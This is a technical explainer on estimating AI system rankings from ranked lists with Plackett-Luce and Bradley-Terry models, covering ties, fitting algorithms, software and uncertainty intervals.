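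Splitting a list into all of its pairs is legitimate because, under the Plackett-Luce model, every pair within a longer list follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same worths. The pairwise win rates are therefore right on average, and with enough lists the fitted worths approach the true ones, a property called *consistency*. Han and Xu explain why dependence within a list does not prevent this. The fitted worths are those that make each system's predicted average place match its observed average place, and an average has the correct expected value whether or not the results behind it are independent.

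Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, compared using all pairs from each ranking with maximum likelihood on the full lists. On simulated rankings of ten items, using all pairs was about as accurate and much faster. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi it was less accurate, which they attribute to the Plackett-Luce model fitting those data poorly.

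Keeping only some of the pairs can give wrong answers, however much data there is. For the worths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, here are the win rates an evaluator would see in the long run:

| Pairs kept from each list of three | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.625 | 0.714 | 0.600 |
| First place against each of the others | 0.625 | 0.714 | 0.600 |
| Last place against each of the others | 0.669 | 0.762 | 0.613 |
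| Neighboring places only | 0.595 | 0.663 | 0.584 |
| First against second only | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.533 |
| First against last only | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.632 |

Only the first two rows are correct. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, prove that, to be correct, a split that pairs an item with any item below it must pair it with all the items below it. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) extends the rule to fits by likelihood. The rule holds because, at any stage where A and B both remain, the odds that A rather than B wins equal the ratio of their worths, whichever other systems remain. Pairing the stage's winner with every remaining system preserves those odds. A split that keeps only neighbors counts a pair only when the loser lands directly below the winner, and the chance of that depends on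 the other systems.

The last-place row is wrong only for the top-down model. Under the bottom-up model, pairing the last item with each of the others is correct, and the first-place split is biased.

The bias can be much larger when worths are further apart. In *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) take three items with worths 14, 5 and 1 and keep only the result between first and second place. The middle item should beat the weakest 83% of the time, but in these data it does so only 56% of the time. The weakest item reaches the top two only when it has done unusually well, so the recorded results overstate its strength. Logging only the winner and runner-up introduces this bias, while picking the pair of places at random avoids it.

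Unordered groups also affect which pairwise results can be used. Suppose a judge ranks six answers as A, {B, C, D}, E, F, with B, C and D in no particular order. This ranking implies twelve pairwise results. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that weighting all twelve equally gives inconsistent estimates. The fix is to keep only the pairs in which the winner's exact place is known, here A over the other five and E over F. All pairs with the same winner must get the same weight, and Khetan and Oh recommend 1 divided by the number of items below that winner. A's five results each get a weight of 1/5, and E's single result gets a weight of 1. In their simulations on lists that rank only the top few items, this weighting was as accurate as maximum likelihood and more accurate than equal weights.

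Correct worths do not guarantee correct error bars. If 12 evenly matched systems appear in a list, A is equally likely to record any number of wins from 0 to 11, and the variance of that number is 11.9. Eleven independent coin flips would have a variance of 2.75. Software that treats the pairs as independent therefore understates the variance by a factor of 4.3, or (n + 1)/3 for n systems, and its intervals are too narrow by the square root of that. For evenly matched systems and many lists, the figures are:

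| Systems per list | Pairs implied | Worth in independent votes | Votes per answer shown | True coverage of a "95%" interval from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 87% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.09 | 83% |
| 12 | 66 | 17.8 | 1.48 | 65% |

The error is minor with lists of three, but with lists of twelve a nominal 95% interval misses the true value about a third of the time. Using the formula for whole rankings avoids this.

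### Ties

Judges often call two answers equally good. The Bradley-Terry model gives a tie probability zero, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that this is a real difficulty for chatbot votes, where ties are frequent. Suppose A and B meet 100 times, with 50 wins for A, 20 for B and 30 ties. The gap between them depends on what the evaluator does with the ties:

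| Treatment of ties | Worth of A divided by worth of B | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50/20 = 2.50 | 159 points |
| Count each as half a win for both | 65/35 = 1.86 | 108 points |
| Rao-Kupper model | 2.00 | 120 points |
| Davidson model | 2.50 | 159 points |

The same votes give gaps that differ by 50 points, so a published rating means little unless its makers state how they handled ties.

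Counting a tie as half a win for each system pulls their two worths together. Dropping ties preserves the odds among decisive votes but discards evidence that the systems are close. If A and B tied all 100 times, dropping ties would leave no data on the pair.

The two tie models each add one number that describes how common ties are. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, a judge cannot tell two answers apart when the difference between them falls below a threshold. With worths a and b and a threshold number θ of at least 1, A wins with probability a/(a + θb), B wins with probability b/(b + θa), and the rest is the probability of a tie. The example gives θ = 2. In the model that the statistician R. R. Davidson proposed in 1970, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

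A wins : B wins : tie = a : b : δ√(ab).

The example gives δ = 0.95. Two equal systems tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), which is 32% here. Ties become rarer as the worths move apart, so when there are three or more systems, frequent ties between two of them pull their worths together. Among votes that are not ties, the Bradley-Terry odds still hold. The PlackettLuce package documentation includes a fit of the model to Davidson's own data, in which people compared six brands of chocolate pudding two at a time. The fit gives δ = 0.747, so two equally good puddings would tie 27% of the time.

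Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend this to any number of items. A group of t tied items wins a stage with probability proportional to

δₜ × (product of their worths)^(1/t),

where δ₁ = 1, and δ₂, δ₃ and so on describe how common two-way, three-way and larger ties are. Turner and colleagues use this rule at every stage of a ranking. With worths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, δ₂ = 0.5 and no three-way ties, the six possible winners of the first stage have these weights:

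- A alone 0.500, B alone 0.300, C alone 0.200
- A and B tied 0.194, A and C tied 0.158, B and C tied 0.122

The weights add up to 1.474. A wins outright with probability 0.500/1.474, or 0.339, and A and B share first place with probability 0.131.

In a balanced tournament, every group of systems of a given size meets equally often. Firth and colleagues show that the fitted worths then rank the systems in the same order as a simple points table in which tied winners split the points equally. In their example, four players meet in threes, with six points at stake in each contest. They finish on 11, 5, 5 and 3 points, and the fitted worths give the same order. The model is therefore mainly useful when the data are unbalanced or the size of the gaps between systems matters.

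Large ties require a lot of computation. With 12 systems, the first stage has 12 possible outcomes without ties, but 793 if up to four systems may tie. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* warns that ties among more than four items may not be feasible to compute.

*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* rejects the tie parameter on principle, because the chance that one system beats another would then depend on whether a third system ties with either of them, which conflicts with the choice axiom. It instead averages the log-probability over all possible orders of the tied systems, which for two systems amounts to half a win each. Some survival-analysis software adds up the probabilities of those orders. This assumes that a true order exists and the measurement was too coarse to reveal it. For a tied vote between two answers, the sum is always 1, so this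 has the same effect as dropping the vote. The assumption suits two benchmark scores that agree after rounding. A tie parameter is better suited to a human judge who compares two answers and declares them equal, because that is a definite verdict.

### The comparison graph

The worths can be estimated only if the results link the systems to one another. This can be checked with a *comparison graph*, which has an arrow from each system to every system it has finished above in at least one ranking. There should be a path along the arrows from any system to any other.

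Suppose A beats B in all ten of their votes, B beats C by 6 to 4, and A and C have not met. If we draw an arrow from each winner to the loser, no arrow leads back to A. If A's worth is 10 times B's, the probability of ten straight wins is 0.39. At 100 times it is 0.91, and at 1,000 times it is 0.99. Raising A's worth always improves the fit, so its best estimate is infinite, though the estimated ratio of B's worth to C's is still 1.5. A single loss by A, to either B or C, makes all three estimates finite. For example, if C beats A once, the arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A.

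Suppose A beats B by 6 to 4 and nobody has compared C with either of them. Multiplying C's worth by a million does not change the probability of any observed result, so C could belong anywhere in the table. The same problem arises between groups. Turner and colleagues describe two pairs of items, A with B and C with D, in which each item wins once within its own pair. The data support equal worths within each pair but give no information about how A compares with C. Adding one win for A over C still isn't enough, because neither C nor D has beaten A or B, and the fit therefore puts A and B infinitely far above C and D.

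Real data have such gaps. Four drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter left them out of the analysis. Possible remedies are to drop the system, collect more results or add a few artificial ones.

Full lists close these gaps quickly. One list of 12 systems creates a chain of arrows from first place to last, and if another list ranks the last system above the first, the chain becomes a loop through all 12. Pairwise votes on a new leaderboard can take much longer to do this.

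A connected comparison graph can still leave some rating gaps poorly estimated. If two groups of six systems have thousands of votes within each group but only ten between them, the estimated gap between the groups depends on those ten votes. For evenly matched systems, the standard error of that gap is about 110 rating points, and collecting more votes within the groups does not reduce it.

### Choosing the comparisons

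**Systems per list.** Longer lists give more information per answer shown, but with diminishing returns (see the table of list lengths). Going from two systems to four nearly doubles the information per answer, and going from four to twelve adds only about 50% more. Three to five systems is a reasonable range for careful judgements. Katkuri and colleagues used lists of three, four and five images to train simulated robots, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. On each task, at least one of these lengths roughly matched or beat the pairwise methods. They did not assume that longer was better, since a longer list is more likely to contain images that are hard to tell apart.

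A list of only the top few systems contains little information about weak ones, which rarely appear in it. Khetan and Oh simulated lists of 128 items drawn from 1,024, with 16 positions known in each list. Errors were about equal for strong and weak items when the known positions were scattered through the list, but much larger for weak items when the known positions were the top 16. Full lists are therefore better for deciding which systems to retire.

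Judges may favor whichever answer they read first. If system A's answer always appears first, this advantage inflates A's estimated worth, and more data collected the same way won't remove it. Shuffling the answers for every judgement spreads the advantage evenly, and recording the order shown lets analysts measure it later.

**Balanced appearances.** Khetan and Oh prove that their estimates need fewer lists when all items appear about equally often, and that errors shrink as the links between items become more even. They measure this evenness with the *spectral gap* of a graph that joins items appearing on the same list. The gap is small when only a few votes connect two groups of items, and large when every item shares lists with every other. Exact balance is possible for a small number of systems. For example, a suitable set of 33 lists of four shows each of 12 systems 11 times and brings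 every pair together three times. With more systems, drawing each list at random comes close to balance.

Evaluators can use past results to decide which systems to compare next, for instance to collect more votes on close rivals. But they must not decide whether to keep a result after seeing it, because that creates the same bias as in the winner-and-runner-up data. A system that joins late should meet opponents of all strengths. If it faces only the weakest and always wins, or only the strongest and always loses, its log-worth has no finite estimate.

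## Estimating the worths by maximum likelihood

Once the results are divided into stages, an evaluator can fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the worths that make those stages most probable. For two systems, the ratio of the estimated worths equals the ratio of their wins. For three or more, there is generally no formula, so a program starts from a guess, usually equal worths, and improves it over repeated passes.

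### The log-likelihood has one peak

The probability of all the results together is the product of the probabilities of their stages. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, called the *log-likelihood*. If θᵢ is the log-worth of item i, a stage that item i won contributes

θᵢ − ln(sum of e^θⱼ over every item j available at that stage),

and the log-likelihood adds these terms over every stage of every ranking. Votes, top choices and full lists all go into the same sum.

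The sum is *concave* in the log-worths, which means that it never curves upward along a straight line. If each log-worth changes at its own constant speed, the second derivative of the logarithm in the formula is the variance of those speeds, with each available item weighted by its current chance of winning the stage. A variance is never negative, so subtracting the logarithm adds no upward curve. The remaining term, θᵢ, is linear, and a sum of concave terms is concave. A program that keeps increasing the sum therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

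The log-likelihood is always concave in the log-worths, but not in the worths themselves. For example, if A has worth 1 and beats B, which has worth w, that stage contributes −ln(1 + w) to the log-likelihood, and this curves upward as w changes. This is one reason programs usually search over log-worths.

The slope of the log-likelihood in an item's log-worth is the number of stages the item won minus the number expected under the current worths. At the maximum the two numbers are equal for every item, so a fit is easy to check. Holý and Zouhar calculate these slopes for three teams of very unequal strength. The favorite's slope is only 0.13 when the teams finish in the expected order, but −1.75 when they finish in reverse, and the surprise winner's slope is then 0.98. The influence of one strange ranking is limited, because it can't add more than 1 to an item's slope or subtract more than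 the number of items that finished ahead of it.

### When a finite peak exists

A concave log-likelihood can also keep rising without reaching a maximum. Hunter's condition for ruling this out is that, however the items are divided into two nonempty groups, some item in each group must have finished above some item in the other at least once. Equivalently, the comparison graph must have a directed path from every item to every other.

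If the condition fails, some group never lost to the rest. Raising all the worths in that group together never makes the results less probable, so no single set of worths is best.

Suppose the condition holds and the gap between some upper group and the items below it grows without limit. Some lower item finished above some upper item at least once, and the probability of the stage at which that lower item was chosen would fall toward zero, so the log-likelihood would fall toward minus infinity. The best fit must therefore have finite gaps.

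The likelihood has at most one peak under a weaker condition, that for every split of the items into two groups, some item in one group has appeared in a ranking with some item in the other, whichever ranked higher. Turner and colleagues add that Hunter's condition is necessary for a finite fit only when the data contain no ties. When the model includes a tie parameter, the condition still guarantees a finite fit, but some data that violate it can also have one.

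### The MM algorithm

Hunter's method for maximizing the log-likelihood is the *minorization-maximization* or *MM* algorithm. It replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that never exceeds it and equals it at the current guess. Moving to the peak of the simpler function can't lower the log-likelihood, so the algorithm moves there and repeats.

The hard part of the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the total worth at each stage, because it ties all the items together. The curve −ln x lies above each of its tangents, so for any positive x and y,

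−ln x ≥ 1 − ln y − x/y,

with equality when x = y. Let y be the total worth available at a stage under the current guess, and x the total under a new one. Putting the right-hand side in place of −ln x at every stage gives a function in which each item appears separately. Apart from constants, the part for item i is

(stages i won) × ln wᵢ − wᵢ × (sum of 1/y over the stages where i was available).

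Setting its derivative to zero gives the update:

**new wᵢ = (stages i won) / (sum, over the stages where i was available, of 1 / total worth then available).**

For complete lists, the number of stages an item won is the number of lists in which it didn't finish last, because last place doesn't count as a win. The update is equivalent to multiplying an item's current worth by its actual stage wins and dividing by its predicted ones, so it doubles the worth of an item that won twice as often as predicted.

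For votes between two systems, this is the algorithm Zermelo published in his chess paper. Hunter extended it to rankings of any length and proved that it reaches the unique maximum from any starting point when his condition holds.

### Ten rankings by hand

Suppose ten questions produce the ranking ABC four times, ACB twice, BAC twice, BCA once and CAB once. The condition for a finite peak holds, since ABC puts A above B and B above C, and CAB puts C above A. Here are the stages:

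| Systems available | Times | Won by A | Won by B | Won by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C | 6 | – | 4 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| **Total wins** | | **9** | **7** | **4** |

Start with a worth of 1/3 for each system. The total is 1 when all three are available and 2/3 when two are. The first update is

- A: 9 / (10/1 + 3/(2/3) + 1/(2/3)) = 9/16 = 0.563
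- B: 7 / (10/1 + 6/(2/3) + 1/(2/3)) = 7/20.5 = 0.341
- C: 4 / (10/1 + 6/(2/3) + 3/(2/3)) = 4/23.5 = 0.170

Dividing these by their sum, 1.074, gives 0.524, 0.318 and 0.158. The second update gives 0.566, 0.289 and 0.145 after rescaling, and the worths converge to about 0.589, 0.272 and 0.139. The log-likelihood rises from −17.92 at the start to −15.44 after the first update, −15.35 after the second and −15.33 at convergence.

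We can check the limit by substituting it back into the update. The total worth of each pair is then 0.861 for A and B, 0.728 for A and C, and 0.411 for B and C.

- A: 9 / (10 + 3/0.728 + 1/0.861) = 9/15.28 = 0.589
- B: 7 / (10 + 6/0.411 + 1/0.861) = 7/25.76 = 0.272
- C: 4 / (10 + 6/0.411 + 3/0.728) = 4/28.72 = 0.139

All three worths are unchanged. The predicted wins also match the actual wins. For A, the model predicts 10 × 0.589 + 3 × 0.589/0.728 + 0.589/0.861 = 9.0 stage wins, and A won 9. If C is set at 1,000 rating points, B has 1,116 and A has 1,250.

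C came first in only one of the ten rankings, but its fitted chance of coming first is 13.9% because its three wins at the second stage also raise the estimate. Ten rankings are very little data, and the next section covers how far off such estimates can be.

### Why the MM algorithm can be slow

In this example, the MM algorithm converges quickly, with each pass reducing the error to about 38% of its previous value. Convergence is much slower when few results connect one part of the comparison graph to another, because each pass then changes the relative worths of the two groups only slightly.

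Slow convergence makes it easy to stop too soon. If each pass leaves 99.9% of the remaining error, a log-worth that moved by 0.001 in the last pass is still about 1.0, or 174 rating points, from its limit. Comparing actual with predicted stage wins is a safer test than checking whether the ratings have stopped changing. The PlackettLuce package uses such a comparison to decide when to stop, and extrapolates to speed up the final iterations.

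### Three faster methods

**Spectral methods.** *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) restates the condition for the likelihood's peak in terms of a random walk. The walker stands on one system at a time and moves to systems that have beaten it. At each stage of a ranking, the rate of moving from each loser to the winner increases by 1 divided by the total worth of the systems still available. If the rates are computed from the maximum-likelihood worths, the long-run share of time the walker spends on each system is proportional to its worth.

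The correct worths are unknown, so the method starts with equal worths for all systems and computes the long-run shares, which any linear algebra library can do. For the ten rankings, this gives worths of 0.593, 0.265 and 0.141, already close to the maximum-likelihood estimate. Putting these worths into the rates and repeating the calculation leads to that estimate.

A single pass is sometimes accurate enough. Maystre and Grossglauser's single-pass ratings differed from the maximum-likelihood ratings by about 6 points (root mean square) on a set of sushi preferences and by about 34 on Hunter's car races. Splitting the lists into pairs first raised these differences to about 23 and 130 points. But on 95,281 votes between animated images, the single-pass ratings differed by about 223 points, so it is safer to repeat the passes until the ratings stop changing.

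**Newman's iteration.** Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged Zermelo's equation for two-way votes and got an update that is just as simple and sometimes over a hundred times faster. Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi (2025), in *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons*, extended it to whole rankings:

new wᵢ = (sum, over the stages i won, of the losers' share of the total worth) / (sum, over the stages i lost, of 1 / total worth).

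Beating strong opponents therefore adds more to the numerator than beating weak ones. The MM update instead counts every win equally in the numerator and accounts for the opponents' strength only in the denominator.

The program must update the systems one at a time and use each new worth immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, found that updating all the systems at once may never converge, and that the speed gain comes more from one-at-a-time updating than from the new formula. For example, suppose A beats B in six votes out of ten, so the correct ratio of A's worth to B's is 1.5. The formula sets A's worth to 1.5 times B's, and B's worth to A's divided by 1.5. If the worths start equal and both are updated at once, the ratio alternates between 1 and 2.25 forever. Updating A first and then B gives 1.5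 immediately.

Newman proved that the one-at-a-time version reaches the maximum for two-way votes. Yeung and colleagues also fitted the model to several real datasets, once with whole results and once with the results split into pairs. Whole results generally gave better predictions for football tournaments, lists of authors and preference surveys, but pairs did just as well for elections to a psychologists' association.

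**Newton-type optimizers.** Newton's method approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current guess, then moves to the quadratic's maximum. It converges in very few steps near the peak, but can overshoot when it starts far away. Suppose A and B have five wins each, so the maximum-likelihood difference in log-worth is 0, and the program starts from 3. The first step goes to −7, and the second to about +551. To prevent this, the program can accept a step only if it raises the log-likelihood, and otherwise shorten it or take an MM step instead.

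Hunter needed that safeguard on the NASCAR results, where four of the ten steps were MM steps. The Newton fit took about 14.5 million arithmetic operations and the MM fit 0.22 million. Most of the difference came from inverting a matrix at every Newton step, because the work for that grows with the cube of the number of items. Quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS and L-BFGS approximate the curvature from past slopes. In the PlackettLuce package, L-BFGS is typically the fastest option, but the default is iterative scaling because it is reliable. Iterative scaling is equivalent to the MM algorithm when there are no ties.

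Here is how the four methods do on the ten rankings, starting from equal worths. Each cell gives the worths of A, B and C, rescaled to add up to 1:

| Pass | MM | Newman's iteration | Spectral | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524, 0.318, 0.158 | 0.551, 0.305, 0.144 | 0.593, 0.265, 0.141 | 0.592, 0.254, 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.566, 0.289, 0.145 | 0.593, 0.268, 0.139 | 0.589, 0.272, 0.139 | 0.588, 0.272, 0.140 |
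| 3 | 0.581, 0.278, 0.142 | 0.588, 0.272, 0.139 | 0.589, 0.272, 0.139 | 0.589, 0.272, 0.139 |

Counting passes flatters the last two columns, since one spectral or Newton pass takes more work than one MM pass. Maystre and Grossglauser therefore measured running times on five datasets, stopping when the log-worths were within 0.01 of the maximum-likelihood values (root mean square):

| Data | Items | Results | MM | Repeated spectral | Newton |
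|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car races | 83 | 36 rankings | 0.10 s | 0.08 s | failed |
| Sushi | 100 | 5,000 rankings | 1.09 s | 0.42 s | 10.45 s |
| Animated images | 5,503 | 95,281 votes | 110 s | 22 s | 72 s |
| Chess | 6,174 | 63,421 games | 56 s | 44 s | 49 s |
| YouTube videos | 16,187 | 1,128,704 votes | 22,444 s | 414 s | failed |

On the video dataset, where the comparison graph was very poorly connected, the MM algorithm took over six hours and the spectral method took seven minutes. Newton's method, run with an off-the-shelf solver and no special safeguards, failed on two of the five datasets.

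An AI leaderboard is usually far smaller than this. With 200 systems, any of the four methods takes seconds at most if the program is well written, so an evaluator can choose by convenience. The quality of the program can matter more than the method. When Turner and colleagues timed three R packages that all used the MM algorithm on 5,000 sushi rankings, the packages took 0.14, 1.4 and 23 seconds.

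### Fitting the bottom-up model

The ordinary program can fit the bottom-up model if we reverse every list, so that the last item comes first. The numbers it returns then measure how readily each system is eliminated, so they are the reciprocals of the worths. Taking their reciprocals and rescaling gives the worths. Skipping the reciprocals would reverse the ranking.

For the ten rankings, the reversed lists are CBA four times, BCA twice, CAB twice, ACB once and BAC once. The program returns 0.139 for A, 0.272 for B and 0.589 for C. The reciprocals, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.572, 0.293 and 0.135, compared with 0.589, 0.272 and 0.139 from the top-down model.

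The log-likelihood is −15.33 for both models, so these data give no reason to prefer either one. The values are equal because reversing all ten lists and swapping the names A and C happens to give the same ten lists. With real data the two values differ, and an evaluator can compare them directly because both models have the same number of parameters.

Reversal works for full lists and for full lists of a subset, but not for lists that give only the top few places.

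### A system that always wins

Suppose a fourth system, D, comes first in all ten rankings, followed by A, B and C in the same orders as before. D is available at only ten stages and wins them all. The total worth at each of these stages is the combined worth of all four systems, so the MM update sets D's new worth to that total, which is always larger than its old worth. The ratio of D's worth to the combined worth of the other three increases by about 1.5 at every pass and never converges.

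A program with a limit on the number of passes will still print a rating for D. On the same data, D is about 970 points above A if the program stops after 100 passes and about 1,370 points above A if it stops after 1,000. Newman's update makes the problem obvious, because D lost no stages and so the first pass divides by zero. The ratings of A, B and C relative to one another are fine in either case.

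A simple remedy is to leave D out of the fit and list it as unbeaten, without a rating. Hunter likewise left out the drivers who always finished last. An evaluator who wants a number for every system usually adds a few artificial results. The PlackettLuce package adds a hypothetical system, called a ghost, with a fixed worth. Every real system gets half a win and half a loss against the ghost, which connects each pair of systems in both directions in the comparison graph.

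With these *pseudo-rankings*, D comes out 620 points above A. That number depends heavily on the weight of the artificial results:

| Artificial wins and losses per system | D's lead over A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 of each | about 890 points |
| 0.5 of each (package default) | 620 points |
| 1 of each | about 510 points |

The ten real rankings show only that D is very strong. D's exact rating depends on the setting, so a leaderboard that includes an unbeaten system should state the setting next to the rating. The rating also rises as D gets more first places. With 100 first places out of 100 and the default setting, D's lead would grow by about 400 points.

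Pseudo-rankings also pull all the systems' ratings toward one another, an effect statisticians call *shrinkage*. In this example, the gap between A and B falls from 134 points to 123, and the gap between B and C from 116 to 108. The effect is strongest for systems with few real results and fades as results accumulate. P. J. Jones drove in only one of Hunter's 36 races and finished fourth. The plain fit puts Jones 360 points above Mark Martin, who drove in all 36 and finished twelfth on average. The package's default pseudo-rankings reduce that lead to 224 points and also give finite ratings to the four drivers who always finished last.

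The PlackettLuce package uses pseudo-rankings by default, even when they aren't needed, because a little shrinkage typically reduces both the bias and the variance of the estimates. An evaluator probably wants this shrinkage when a new AI system has a handful of lucky wins, but it also delays recognition of a new system that really is far ahead.

A *prior*, a probability distribution for the worths chosen before seeing the data, can serve the same purpose. Newman and Yeung et al. both use a logistic prior on each log-worth. In the update, this prior has exactly the same effect as one win and one loss against a ghost of worth 1, so it corresponds to the last row of the table. Their programs then search for the most probable worths given the prior and the data. One can also simulate the whole range of plausible worths, for instance by Gibbs sampling.

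The Python library choix has a setting called alpha for this purpose. In its spectral method, alpha adds a small constant to every rate of the random walk, as if every system had beaten every other by a small amount. choix's *Notes on Regularization* recommends starting with a value around 0.0001 if the program doesn't converge, and raising it if needed. A value that small mainly helps the program finish, and still leaves an unbeaten system with an enormous rating.

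### Software

Before choosing a program, check which kinds of results it accepts. Several popular leaderboard tools fit only two-way votes.

| Program | Language | Data it fits | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlackettLuce | R | Full lists and lists of a subset | Yes |
| PLMIX | R | Full lists and top-few lists | No |
| hyper2 | R | Lists of a subset and top-few lists | No |
| choix | Python | Votes, lists of a subset, top choices | No |
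| Arena-Rank | Python | Two-way votes | See below |
| Evalica | Python | Two-way votes | Yes |

PlackettLuce is the natural choice for lists with ties, and it also calculates standard errors. It has no direct way to enter a top-three list from ten systems. Entering the other seven as tied for last is a mistake, because the program would treat them as actually tied. choix can use the exact likelihood for such a list if the evaluator enters it as three top choices: the first system over the other nine, the second over the remaining eight, and the third over the remaining seven.

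LMArena, the company behind a large public chatbot leaderboard, released Arena-Rank, the code that calculates its ratings. The package fits the Bradley-Terry model and an extension that adjusts for features such as the style of an answer. It is more than 30 times as fast as the company's earlier code, partly because it calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of refitting the model many times. The announcement doesn't describe a separate tie parameter, so anyone with many tied votes may want to check how the current version counts them.

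Evalica offers the Bradley-Terry model, Newman's method with ties, Elo ratings and several simpler scores. Ustalov (2024), in *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica*, timed Evalica on 1.7 million votes between 129 chatbots. Its Bradley-Terry fit took 1.2 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the code then used for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

An evaluator who has ranked lists can still use Arena-Rank or Evalica by splitting each list into all its pairs, but should then calculate the confidence intervals by resampling whole lists.

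## How certain the worths and ranks are

The ten rankings put A 134 rating points above B and 250 above C, but another ten questions could easily have given different numbers. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty from the curvature of the log-likelihood, by refitting the model to resampled data, or by simulating plausible worths. All three methods assume that the Plackett-Luce model is right, so their estimates don't include errors from a wrong model.

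### Standard errors from the curvature

Near its peak, the log-likelihood looks like an upside-down parabola. If the parabola is narrow, worths slightly away from the best fit make the data much less probable, so the estimate is precise. For the ten rankings, the parabola is wide. Forcing A and B to have equal worths and refitting C lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.80, from −15.33 to −16.13. By the usual large-sample rule, a 95% interval includes every value that lowers the log-likelihood by less than 1.92, so the data don't rule out equal worths for A and B.

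With n votes between two systems, the curvature is n × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the first system wins. The standard error of the difference in their log-worths is 1 divided by the square root of the curvature. With 100 votes between equal systems, the curvature is 25 and the standard error is 0.2, or about 35 rating points.

With more than two systems, each stage adds pᵢ × pⱼ to the link between every pair of systems still available, where pᵢ and pⱼ are their chances of winning that stage. For A and B in the ten rankings, the ten first stages add 10 × 0.589 × 0.272 = 1.60 and the one stage with only A and B adds 0.22, for a total of 1.82. The same sum gives 1.28 for A and C and 1.72 for B and C. The links combine like electrical conductances. A and B have a direct link of 1.82 and an indirect link through C of 1/(1/1.28 + 1/1.72), about 0.74. Together these come to 2.55,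 so the gap between A and B has a variance of 1/2.55 = 0.39 and a standard error of 0.63, or 109 points. Software gets the same answer by inverting the matrix of second derivatives.

The 95% interval for A's lead over B is therefore 134 ± 1.96 × 109, which runs from −79 to 347 points. This means A might beat B in 39% to 88% of matches. The interval for A's lead over C runs from 19 to 482 points.

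Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, prove that a simpler formula works when there are many systems. The variance of a system's log-worth is 1 divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over the stages at which the system was available, and the variance of the gap between two systems is the sum of their variances. With only three systems, the formula overstates the uncertainty, giving A's lead over B a standard error of 135 points instead of 109.

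### Quasi-variances

Only gaps have standard errors. A table that prints an error next to each rating has silently chosen a reference, and the errors change with the choice:

| System | Rating | Error, C as reference | Error, A as reference | Error, average as reference | Quasi standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | 118 | 0 | 66 | 82 |
| B | 1,116 | 110 | 109 | 62 | 71 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 118 | 67 | 85 |

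The zeros do not mean that anyone knows the reference system's strength exactly. Errors of 66 and 118 measure different gaps, so A's rating is not more precise just because its error is 66. In the chocolate pudding data, Turner and colleagues get standard errors in log-worth of about 0.19 when the reference is the first brand and about 0.12 when it is the average. Their package prints these numbers next to tests of whether each brand differs from the reference. They also advise against testing on the worth scale, because worths that add up to 1 must lie between 0 and 1, and a normal approximation fails near those limits.

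*Quasi-variances* solve the problem by giving each system one number, chosen so that the variance of the gap between any two systems is the sum of their numbers. The square root of a system's quasi-variance is its quasi standard error. A and B have quasi standard errors of 82 and 71, so the standard error of their gap is the square root of 82² + 71², or 109. The match is exact for three systems, which have three gaps and three quasi-variances. Larger sets have more gaps than quasi-variances, so the match is approximate, but for the six puddings the error is below 0.8% for every gap.

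Readers usually compare error bars by checking whether they overlap. If two systems have equal quasi standard errors, bars extending 1.96 errors each way stop overlapping only when the gap between the systems exceeds 3.92 errors, but a 95% test finds a difference once the gap exceeds 2.77. Bars extending 1.39 errors each way make the overlap check agree with the test.

### What to resample in a bootstrap

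The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with repeated refitting:

1. Draw as many units as the data contain, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Refit the model and record the rating gaps of interest.
3. Repeat about a thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each gap as a 95% interval.

The choice of what to resample matters more than the number of repeats. Suppose 50 raters cast 20 votes each. Votes by the same rater resemble one another, because one rater may like long answers and another may always prefer the same system. If each rater casts m votes and two votes by the same rater have correlation r, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent votes. With m = 20 and r = 0.1, that is 2.9, so the 1,000 votes carry as much information as 345 independent ones. Resampling single votes treats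 them as independent and gives intervals 1.7 times too narrow. Resampling raters, with each drawn rater's votes kept together, gives the right width.

The same goes for prompts when several raters judge answers to each one, and for games when one game produces several results. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) groups the votes by game when testing whether AI players favor finalists from their own developer, because everyone voting in a game chooses between the same two finalists. If each rater and each prompt accounts for many votes, it is safest to bootstrap by rater and by prompt separately and report the wider interval. With only five raters, no resampling scheme can reveal much about how raters differ, so more raters are needed.

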